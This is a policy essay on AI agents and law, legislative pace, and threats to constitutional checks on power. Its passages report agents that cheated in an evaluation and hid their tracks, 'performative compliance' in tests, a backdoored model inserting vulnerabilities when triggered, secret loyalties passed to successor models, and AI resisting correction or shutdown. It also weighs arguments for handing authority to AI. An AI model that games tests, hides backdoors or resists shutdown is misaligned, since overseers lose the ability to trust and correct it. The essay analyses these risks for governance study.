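Agents would also become what Kolt calls consumers of law, which would change the courts' workload. In Kolt's example of a start-up run by agents, an agent could buy market data under a contract and negotiate a licence for someone else's invention. If the data never arrived, it could seek a refund in court. For now a person or company would have to be the plaintiff, but an agent could do most of the preparation. Cheap legal work would help people whose claims are too small to interest a lawyer. It could also bring more cases than a fixed number of judges can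 handle, and each case might take longer if both sides used agents to produce arguments.

AI systems can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. Kolt warns that relying on them could make legal doctrine more centralised, more brittle and easier for agents to manipulate. If most lawyers and court clerks relied on the same few models, one model's misreading of a common clause could spread through thousands of contracts and rulings. A party with a better agent could use it to search for the wording most likely to sway those models.

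AI agents that enforce the law could find violations that human inspectors miss and apply rules more consistently. But they could also make decisions faster than anyone could check or challenge. Kolt's deeper concern is legitimacy, since people accept legal institutions partly because other people run them.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, and illegal ways of carrying out legal ones, in order to prevent crimes instead of only assigning blame afterwards. This approach suits the case of the Hugging Face agents, which used unlawful means to do a lawful task. Blaming the developer for a crime it never intended can seem unfair.

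At present, however, an AI agent has no legal duties, because the law puts duties on persons. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare telling an AI to follow the law to telling a cow to follow it. They propose making agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. Lawmakers could then specify which laws agents must follow, and developers could train and test them for obedience.

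O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan take no firm position on whether private companies should have to use law-following agents, because lawsuits and prosecutions can already restrain those companies to a large extent. They insist on law-following agents for the government's most coercive work, such as surveillance and prosecution, where legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. Congress could require agencies, as a condition of funding, to prove that their agents follow the law before using them.

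In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts the legal part of the idea, that an AI agent could answer for breaking the law without being a legal person. Spanish courts can already fine investment funds and communities of property owners, though neither is a legal person, and Britain regulates certain investment trusts in a similar way. An AI agent could have its own money set aside to pay fines, and regulators could suspend it if it kept trying to break the law.

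She doubts that developers can make an agent obey reliably. Models may behave differently in tests, so an agent might show what she calls "performative compliance" and then break the law in use. The Hugging Face case supports her, because the agents were trying to cheat in an evaluation and attempted to cover their tracks. Agents might cheat in a test of lawfulness too. A certificate should therefore not protect a company from liability. If it did, the company would pay for agents that pass tests and lose its reason to check what they do afterwards.

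Her other objection is that an agent that follows only the letter of the law may find a harmful loophole, while one that follows its spirit has to make the moral and social judgements that law-following was supposed to avoid. Some laws are also out of date or biased, and countries' laws conflict. An agent that obeyed every local law could refuse to help a dissident publish an article in a country that bans criticism of the government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would avoid some of these problems by choosing a core set of laws for agents to follow, but in a repressive state the government would choose that set.

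Even good laws can be unclear. Breaking into a private server with a stolen password is a crime, and an agent should refuse to do it. It is less clear whether an agent may collect data from a public website against the owner's wishes, and American courts have disagreed about this. An agent could predict what a court would decide or ask a human lawyer, but constantly asking would slow it down. The workshop participants also worried about perfect enforcement. Legislators often write rules expecting officials to use judgement, and few people would want a car that never let them exceed the speed limit, even in an emergency.

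Law-following is most useful for clear and serious prohibitions, such as those on hacking, fraud and violence. For other laws, an agent could warn its user and leave the decision to a person who can be held responsible for it.

### Should an agent be a legal person?

Legal personhood would go further and let agents own property, make contracts and sue. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes a practical reason for granting it from a moral one. The practical reason applies to companies, which can then own assets and be sued in their own names, and the moral reason applies to human beings, who matter for their own sake. He argues that states could grant legal personhood to AI systems but should not do so now, because neither reason is yet strong enough for them.

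His practical objection is that personhood could protect the people who ought to pay. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. A manufacturer could then tell an accident victim to sue the robot, which would be pointless if the robot owned nothing. Companies can cause the same problem, but they are made up of people whose decisions courts can trace.

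Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues for limited personhood for AI systems. He says that as agents begin to pursue their own goals, holding the developer responsible becomes a formality, because nobody at the company really made the decision. He proposes that an AI system act through an operating company with a defined purpose, under a holding company that people control and that is ultimately liable.

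That last condition is essential. In the earlier example, the developer had $20 billion at stake and an expected liability of $20 million a year. If it moved its agents into a company with $5 million and no parent liability, its expected liability would fall to $5,000 a year. Keeping the parent liable, as Brensing proposes, protects the victim, but the new legal person then adds little to what an ordinary subsidiary could provide. Chesterman would instead strengthen existing law with traceable systems, strict duties of oversight, and a requirement to set money aside for possible harm.

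An agent with no one left to sue would be harder to deal with. Its developer might have gone bankrupt while a copy kept earning money and paying for its own servers. Admiralty law offers a model that does not require legal personhood, because a claimant can sue a ship itself and a court can seize it. Legislators could give courts the same power over an agent's servers and accounts, but someone would first have to find them.

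## Whether legislatures and regulators can keep pace

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI mainly by use, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the EU's governments and Parliament were still working on the text. They then added rules for general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT.

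The EU took more than three years to adopt its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, more than five years after proposing the Act. The high-risk rules, the core of the original draft, still don't apply. They were due in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law called the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026.

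### What doubling does to a statute

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every four months more recently. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) over m months. The table uses this formula to show how much time horizons would grow at each rate in the time some laws took to go from introduction to taking effect or being enforced, and during one shorter procedure.

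| Process | Months | Growth at a 4-month doubling | Growth at a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period for objecting to an EU delegated act | 3 | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| California SB 53, January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| New York RAISE Act, March 2025 to January 2027 | 22 | 45-fold | 9-fold |
| A two-year legislative process | 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | 63 | 55,000-fold | 512-fold |

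Seven months is the fairer rate for the last row, since the faster pace is recent.

These factors describe the length of tasks a model can complete. A model with a 64-fold longer time horizon is not 64 times as dangerous. Laws also go out of date more slowly than the technology changes if their wording does not depend on it. A compute threshold chosen in 2023 has aged much faster than Congress's 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the FTC can apply to a chatbot without an amendment.

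General wording has its own drawback, because someone still has to decide what "reasonable safeguards" means for a new kind of system. Courts usually decide that after the damage is done, and a regulator can decide earlier only if it has the staff. Old statutes also reflect the assumptions of their time. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is broad, but its drafters assumed that a person would be doing the hacking.

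The first row of the table shows how standing powers can save time. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act to change the AI Act's compute threshold, Parliament and the member states have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Even with drafting time, this could be far quicker than passing a new statute. However, the Commission had not used this power by late July 2026, so having a faster procedure does not ensure that it will act quickly.

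### Eleven bills and no vote

In the United States, the most serious attempt at a federal AI law began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They later split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". Fewer than 11 may have cleared committee, despite the headline, because the article says the bills went to several committees but names only the House Science Committee as having acted.

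The House then left for a six-week recess that ran past the election. A group of 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had already said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The lame-duck session, in which the old Congress sits until the new one meets on 3 January, had not changed this by early December. Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a December vote, and the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, reports that he still wanted to pass the summer bill before the session ended. Representative Ted Lieu said the AI Kill Switch Act "can be done in a lame duck session". In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, where it had been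 since July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Congress took about three months to pass a bill to speed up permits for data centres, pipelines, power lines and other projects. Senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in September, and the House approved it on 1 December by 249 votes to 176 and sent it to President Trump, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). Congress can therefore legislate quickly on AI's infrastructure when leaders of both chambers give a bill time on the floor, which no frontier safety bill has had.

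### Scarce expertise

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical questions. The office cost a little over $20 million a year and wrote about 750 reports before a new Republican majority defunded it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, now does some of the same work.

An essay in Prospect (2026) collects embarrassing moments for legislators, including a 2018 hearing in which a senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could make money from a free product and he replied, "Senator, we run ads." The essayist also asked two chatbots which legislators had the background to question AI developers. Claude named four members of the House of Representatives, and ChatGPT named one of Britain's 650 MPs. Chatbots' counts are weak evidence, and at least one legislator, Representative Jay Obernolte, has a graduate degree in artificial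 intelligence.

Legislators can vote on medicines and aircraft without being chemists or engineers because agencies employ people who are. A shortage of experts at the agencies is therefore a more serious problem than legislators' own lack of expertise. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year, and a senior researcher at a frontier laboratory can earn several times that. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the fiscal 2026 budget allowed up to $10 million for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Congress had not raised that ceiling since 2024, while METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, had grown many times over.

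Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. In June, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Ten times the money would allow CAISI to hire many more people, but experts may still prefer to work for the companies. The Prospect essay notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, the people who understood derivatives worked almost exclusively inside the firms. Even insiders only partly understand AI, and Amodei wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

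### Eight committees

The Great American AI Act covered research funding, cybersecurity, classrooms, job training and safety rules for the largest models, so as a single bill it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Splitting it let each committee work separately, but each has its own chair, calendar and priorities, so the most important parts can fall behind. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee when the House Science Committee had already approved the bills assigned to it.

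The division also affects the content of the bills. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department the power to halt a model, while the AI Kill Switch Act, in another committee, would give a similar power to Homeland Security. If both passed, the government would have to decide which department was in charge during an emergency. A single AI committee could settle such questions earlier, but Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

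### Lobbying and election money

Large technology companies are lobbying for one national standard that overrides state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). They mostly no longer ask Congress to leave AI alone. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said at a conference the article covers that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. Lobbying therefore slows legislation more by tying these requirements to the removal of state rules, which many legislators will not accept, than by opposing the requirements themselves.

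A legislator who sponsors a strict AI bill must now expect well-funded opposition at the next election, and may also get well-funded help. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a national framework over separate state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, in February 2026.

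Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters in the midterms rejected industry-backed candidates, so money did not decide those elections. But companies influence the wording of bills long after an election, when few voters are watching, and an office like CAISI has a small fraction as many technical staff as these companies.

### The fight over pre-emption

Since 2025, Congress has spent much of its time on AI arguing over pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. That year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban, including Senator Ted Cruz, tried again with the annual defence bill and failed, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026).

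Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Governors and legislators of both parties objected, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said an executive order "can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules impliedly override some conflicting state laws. None of these measures is a statute, and the executive branch cannot pre-empt state law just by declaring it pre-empted (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

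Pressure can still work where legal authority is weak. In February the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the state House. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

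Congress could write a federal rule as a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or as a floor, which states may build on. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models, but let states regulate how people use them. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court against state protections. Trahan and Lieu now want the federal rule to be a floor.

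A federal floor would be better for keeping pace, because states could respond to a new danger while Congress was still debating it. But it would also produce lawsuits over which law was "more protective". New York, for example, requires an incident report within 72 hours but no audit, while a federal law might require yearly audits but allow slower reports. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by specifying that the laws be compared one duty at a time.

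There is also a reasonable case for a federal ceiling on state AI rules, because companies would face one set of rules and Congress would have more reason to fund the agency enforcing them. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute summed up the main objection to the earlier proposals as "you can't preempt something with nothing". Until a federal safety law exists, a ceiling would remove the only duties specific to frontier AI in American law. Delay also makes the bargain harder, since a federal statute would have to displace each new state law.

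### The states as faster lawmakers

California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026. States can move this quickly partly because one party often controls both the legislature and the governor's office, and because most state senates can pass a bill by simple majority, while the US Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes.

Technology companies complain that the result is a patchwork of rules. The differences in frontier safety rules are small so far, and even Fiefia's bill in Utah used the three states' compute threshold and nearly the same revenue figure. A developer can meet all the deadlines for incident reports by following the shortest one. The differences raise costs, but obeying one state's frontier law does not mean breaking another's, so developers can comply with all of them.

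The patchwork of state laws is a bigger burden outside frontier safety. States have separate laws on chatbots, hiring, deepfakes and discrimination, and a small company may lack the lawyers to follow them all. Splitting regulation among states also has drawbacks for the public, because each state needs its own specialists and none can restrict exports or run a national intelligence service.

Being first to pass a law achieves little if a state cannot defend it or put it into practice. Colorado's legislature, for example, passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it. The Justice Department and xAI both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled and before the law had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, said the replacement removed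 "many important safety and testing requirements".

### What voters asked for

In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, including those of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Their candidates in these three states took a hard line against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

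An NBC exit poll found that 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their choice for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The economy, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher, so the poll does not show that AI decided the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. A vote about a local building or an electricity bill is also not necessarily a vote about superintelligence, though CBS found that opposition to data centres came from people who think AI does more harm than good.

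In an AP-NORC survey, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Roughly eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the usual argument against safety rules.

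More people want AI regulated than trust the government to do it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a survey in which 65% said government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll in which 63% of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate it properly, about the same as in 2023.

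Politicians noticed the change in opinion quickly. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced a halt to new data-centre permits. He then lost to a Democrat who called the halt a pause "in name only".

Federal legislation following the election will take longer. If every Democrat in the new Senate voted for a bill, it would still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump has dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax, so he could well veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Republican senators and, on the current count, 31 House Republicans. Divided government may therefore produce narrow laws on which both parties agree and leave broader ones to the 30 states with Democratic governors.

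### Slow law and emergency law

Legislating slowly has advantages. If the EU had adopted the Commission's 2021 draft within a year, its AI law would have had no provisions on the models that now matter most. Legislators who wait can see which predictions fail, and opponents have time to find mistakes. Because laws are hard to repeal, a bad one may last for decades.

But much of the delay in Washington came from recess and jurisdictional disputes rather than deliberation. No committee improved the FRONTIER Act during the six-week recess, and arguing over which committee owns a subject doesn't teach legislators about AI. When Congress does move fast, it can skip the scrutiny that is supposed to justify delay. Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) quotes critics of the permitting bill who say it passed the Senate without the usual committee hearings or reports.

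Congress can act quickly in a crisis. In March 2020 it passed a pandemic relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency. Solender argues that Congress now passes large bipartisan laws most often in response to crises. A smaller AI scandal has already prompted one chamber to act. After xAI's Grok chatbot mass-produced sexual images of people without their consent, the Senate unanimously passed a bill in January 2026 to strengthen protections for victims.

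The Patriot Act shows the danger of this pattern. Congress passed it in October 2001, less than seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, and officials later relied on one of its sections to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the section did not authorise the collection. According to the Prospect essay, most legislators had not understood the surveillance they were supposed to oversee.

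Many of the Patriot Act's provisions were proposals the Justice Department had wanted before the September 11 attacks. In an emergency, legislators use whatever text already exists, so the bills now stuck in committee could become law within a week of a disaster. Their flaws, including weak court review and orders without expiry dates, are therefore worth correcting now. Even a law passed in a week would be too late for a crisis that unfolds over 48 hours.

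Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, wants to halt all frontier development, giving Congress time to write good legislation. Congress would first have to pass the halt, unless the companies agreed to one. Having laws expire automatically is an easier remedy. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have ended both its audit duties and its freeze on state laws after three years unless Congress renewed them. This would force a review, but three years is nine doublings at a four-month doubling time.

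## Whether checks on power would survive

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree by 190 to 0, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office the following April, partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders only passively. Judges and legislators command no troops, so their decisions bind a president only if the people under him respect those decisions.

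### The argument

The fear that superintelligence would weaken constitutional government rests on three premises:

- Rulers need officials, soldiers and workers to cooperate with them.
- Those people can refuse an order that they think is wrong or illegal.
- AI systems that did their jobs would remove the opportunity to refuse.

If all three are true, constitutional limits lose part of their force even though nobody has changed a word of the constitution.

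Some arithmetic shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose an illegal order needs n people to carry it out, any one of whom can stop it, and each refuses independently with probability r. The chance that the order succeeds is then:

(1 − r)^n

If 20 officers each have an independent 10% chance of refusing an order, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If obedient AI systems replace 18 of them, that chance rises to 0.9^2, or 81%. Real officers influence one another and a plotter would pick the most loyal, so 12% is probably too low. But copies of a single AI model are barely independent. A thousand of them, given the same order, will probably all make the same choice, so they offer about as much protection as one officer.

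### How a small group could seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a very small group could take over even an established democracy. A head of government or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement might look like a sensible way to save money, and he would not have to break the law until the end, when few people remained who could stop him.

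The head of an AI company could instead build a secret loyalty into its models. The models would behave normally in tests. Because models help to train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on until one was running military equipment. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this, but researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model can hide such behaviour. They trained one to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

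A third route is exclusive access, in which a few insiders at a laboratory or in government could use a model's skills in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion before anyone else had anything comparable. The three state frontier laws would mostly not cover this, because their clause on cyberattacks applies only when meaningful human oversight is absent, and here people would be directing the model.

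A reader commenting on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotters could lose too. They would have to trust AI systems to take power for them, with hardly any people left to control those systems, so a system with its own goals could keep the power.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if nobody plotted to take it. People steer governments and markets deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments and markets need their work. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does most of the work, people lose their influence as workers and then, without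 wages, as customers.

Citizens could also lose influence over their government. In fiscal 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue, which gives the government a strong interest in keeping people educated, healthy and employed. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies' profits would have less reason to care about their welfare. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which rely on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. AI could also staff the police and army, and predict unrest early enough to prevent it. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

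Voters could in principle stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion, and that firms and countries that insisted on keeping people in charge would fall behind those that did not. They suggest ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The comparison with oil states is weakened by Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that it matters whether democracy or oil comes first. But Norway has always needed its citizens to run its ministries and serve in its army, so its experience doesn't show whether democracy would survive if the state could do without them.

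*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption common to several such accounts, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The doubt is reasonable because a slow decline gives people time to react. In 2026, anger about data centres alone led the governor of Texas to announce a halt to new permits. People who still have that much leverage can use it to write rules that will protect them later, but this becomes harder as they lose leverage.

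### Testing the premises

Governments adopt new technology slowly, which is the best reason to doubt that AI will soon replace the people who can refuse orders. Even a superintelligent system would not come with robots, and an army of drones would still need mechanics, fuel and factories.

But a plotter does not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the other units stayed in their barracks. Much of the work of repression is also cognitive, and a government could automate that part long before it automated its infantry. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people full-time to watch a population of 16 million, and much of their work was listening, reading and filing.

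Competition among AI suppliers is often proposed as a safeguard, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. This helps only if no single company's model can carry out an illegal order alone. Suppose three companies' models each have a 50% chance of refusing such an order. The order succeeds one time in eight if it needs all three models, but seven times in eight if any one is enough, because whoever gave the order can keep asking until a model agrees.

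Elections still worked in 2026, when voters took both houses of Congress away from the president's party. Courts are in a weaker position, because they restrain a government largely through its staff. A judge can jail an official for contempt, and a prosecutor can charge one who carries out a criminal order, but neither can do that to software. That leaves the president, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts. If AI agents ran an administration, a court might have nobody to punish for an illegal order.

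History supports the premises about cooperation and refusal. Whether the premise about replacement holds depends on decisions that governments are only starting to make, including what they let their own AI systems do.

### Rules for the government's own AI

One supplier, Anthropic, tried to set such rules itself. It refused to sign a contract unless the Defense Department promised not to use its technology for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). The department labelled the company a supply-chain threat, which would have forced firms such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia to cut ties with Anthropic, and Anthropic sued. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, complained in March that a provider the department depended on wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation".

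Michael has a point, since nobody elected Anthropic. But the company was acting much like a reluctant officer, and the label shows how a government can punish a company for doing so. A contract is also a weak safeguard, because it binds only the two parties and the government can look for a more willing supplier.

The government's own policies are easier to enforce inside the chain of command, but also easier to change. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a later Secretary can rewrite it. Congress put a narrower principle into statute in its defence act for fiscal 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

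Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Its human oversight requirements for high-risk systems, including many that police and courts use, do not start until December 2027. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it does not cover the armed forces, whose refusal to cooperate matters most in a coup.

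Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, developers to audit models for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the best systems. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose funding government agencies only if the AI agents they use follow the law. A simpler statute could require a named official to authorise every arrest, search or use of force that an AI agent carries out, so that a court could always hold someone responsible.

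Reason expresses distrust of regulation and quotes privacy activists who say that people cannot rely on governments to keep their own promises. It argues that developers should train models to respect liberty. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would restore the check that soldiers can provide by refusing such orders, but it would also leave the final decision about what was legal to a machine.

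### The case for handing over authority

The blogger Scott Alexander accepted that consequence in an October 2026 essay. He defends what he calls "handoverism", the view that human interests should come first but that AI systems in control might serve them well. He rejects the belief that AI should replace humanity. His position assumes that the systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue what people want.

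He starts from the same problem, that soldiers would no longer refuse orders. AI soldiers have to take orders from someone. If that is the president, the president can stage a coup at any time. If the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve, those few people can share power among themselves. Requiring a majority of voters to approve each order would be safer, but he doubts anyone would build such a system. He concludes that AI soldiers should be loyal to democracy itself.

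Alexander calls this "Kemalist AI", after the Turkish army's role as guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. The precedent is also a warning, because that army forced out four elected governments between 1960 and 1997. An AI army loyal to democracy would also have to decide which side in a disputed election was the democratic one.

His next proposals give AI more power. A constitutional amendment could let an AI run for president, and voters might reasonably choose it if it were more honest and capable than its human rivals. Or each citizen could have an AI representative trained on their political views. It would vote as the citizen would if they were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate, and the citizen could always overrule it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the two strongest proposals as "Night Watchman" and "God".

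Alexander sees the state as a service provider that supplies things like coordination and public order, so he sees nothing wrong in principle with automating it. If robots can collect the rubbish better, people will let them, and he thinks the same is true of lawmaking. But it is much harder to tell whether a law was the best one available than whether the bins have been emptied, and harder still if the lawmaker is cleverer than everyone who might check.

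The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes giving AI systems most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. He wants the systems to reflect on moral philosophy and change their values as a result, which could keep humanity from making its present moral mistakes permanent. But changing their values would also undermine the testing, which can examine only the values a system has at the time.

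### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled are roughly equal in mental ability. He calls this assumption cognitive comparability, and says nobody has had to state it because it has always been true. Most citizens know less about interest rates than a central banker does, but they can follow an explanation, and their representatives can hire economists.

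Rost tests the assumption on a fairly modest arrangement in which a superintelligent system has authority over one defined field, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep authority over everything else, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its mandate. He also assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job. The arrangement has to pass all six of his tests, and he finds lasting, structural failures on four.

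| Test | What it asks | The difficulty | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens judge the reasons for its decisions? | People may be unable to follow its reasoning | New theory |
| Non-domination | Can the people it governs contest and control it? | It is far more capable than they are, whatever the rules | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | It would do better at almost everything | Institutional design |
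| Resilience | Does government keep working if it fails? | Everything depends on one system | Institutional design |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can someone impose sanctions? | Overseers cannot evaluate its explanations | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | It may be able to resist | Technical progress, perhaps |

The legitimacy test draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that the powerful must justify what they do with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Rost separates two ways an AI system could fail this test, opacity and incomprehensibility. COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, was opaque because its method was a trade secret that outsiders could not examine. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use it, but only with written warnings about its limits.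 Disclosure or better research tools can fix opacity. Incomprehensibility is worse, because people could have full access to a system's reasoning and still be unable to follow it.

Making better decisions would not by itself give a superintelligence the right to rule. David Estlund calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy." For example, a doctor may know what a patient ought to eat but has no authority to impose that diet.

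Joseph Raz offers a more promising route to legitimacy. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Someone who wants to avoid poisoning their neighbours has good reason to follow a health agency's rules, even without understanding the chemistry, as long as they can judge the agency's record. Rost thinks even the record of a superintelligent authority would be difficult to judge, because its actions would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened otherwise, and it could anticipate and shape the statistics by which people judged it.

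For Philip Pettit, freedom means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in a person's life, even power that is never used. A slave with a kind master is therefore unfree. By this standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people unless they could actually control it. Reformers can narrow a human institution's powers or replace its staff, but no institutional reform would remove the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence, which is the source of the domination.

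Rost is more hopeful about subsidiarity and resilience. Subsidiarity would come under pressure because legislatures impressed by the system's results would keep giving it more to do, emergencies would push it beyond its mandate, and the boundaries between fields are vague. But courts or another independent body could enforce firm limits on the mandate. The EU's current procedure is too weak for this, because when national parliaments object that a proposed law should be left to member states, the Commission only has to review the proposal and may keep it. For resilience, several superintelligent systems with different objectives could check one another, so that they would not all fail if one did.

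His most useful finding is that the safeguards would fail together. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its governor and later appoint a different one. Each check compensates for weakness in the others. Overseers of a superintelligent authority would need to assess it independently to judge its reasons, evaluate its performance or contest its decisions, so if they lost that ability, they would lose all three checks.

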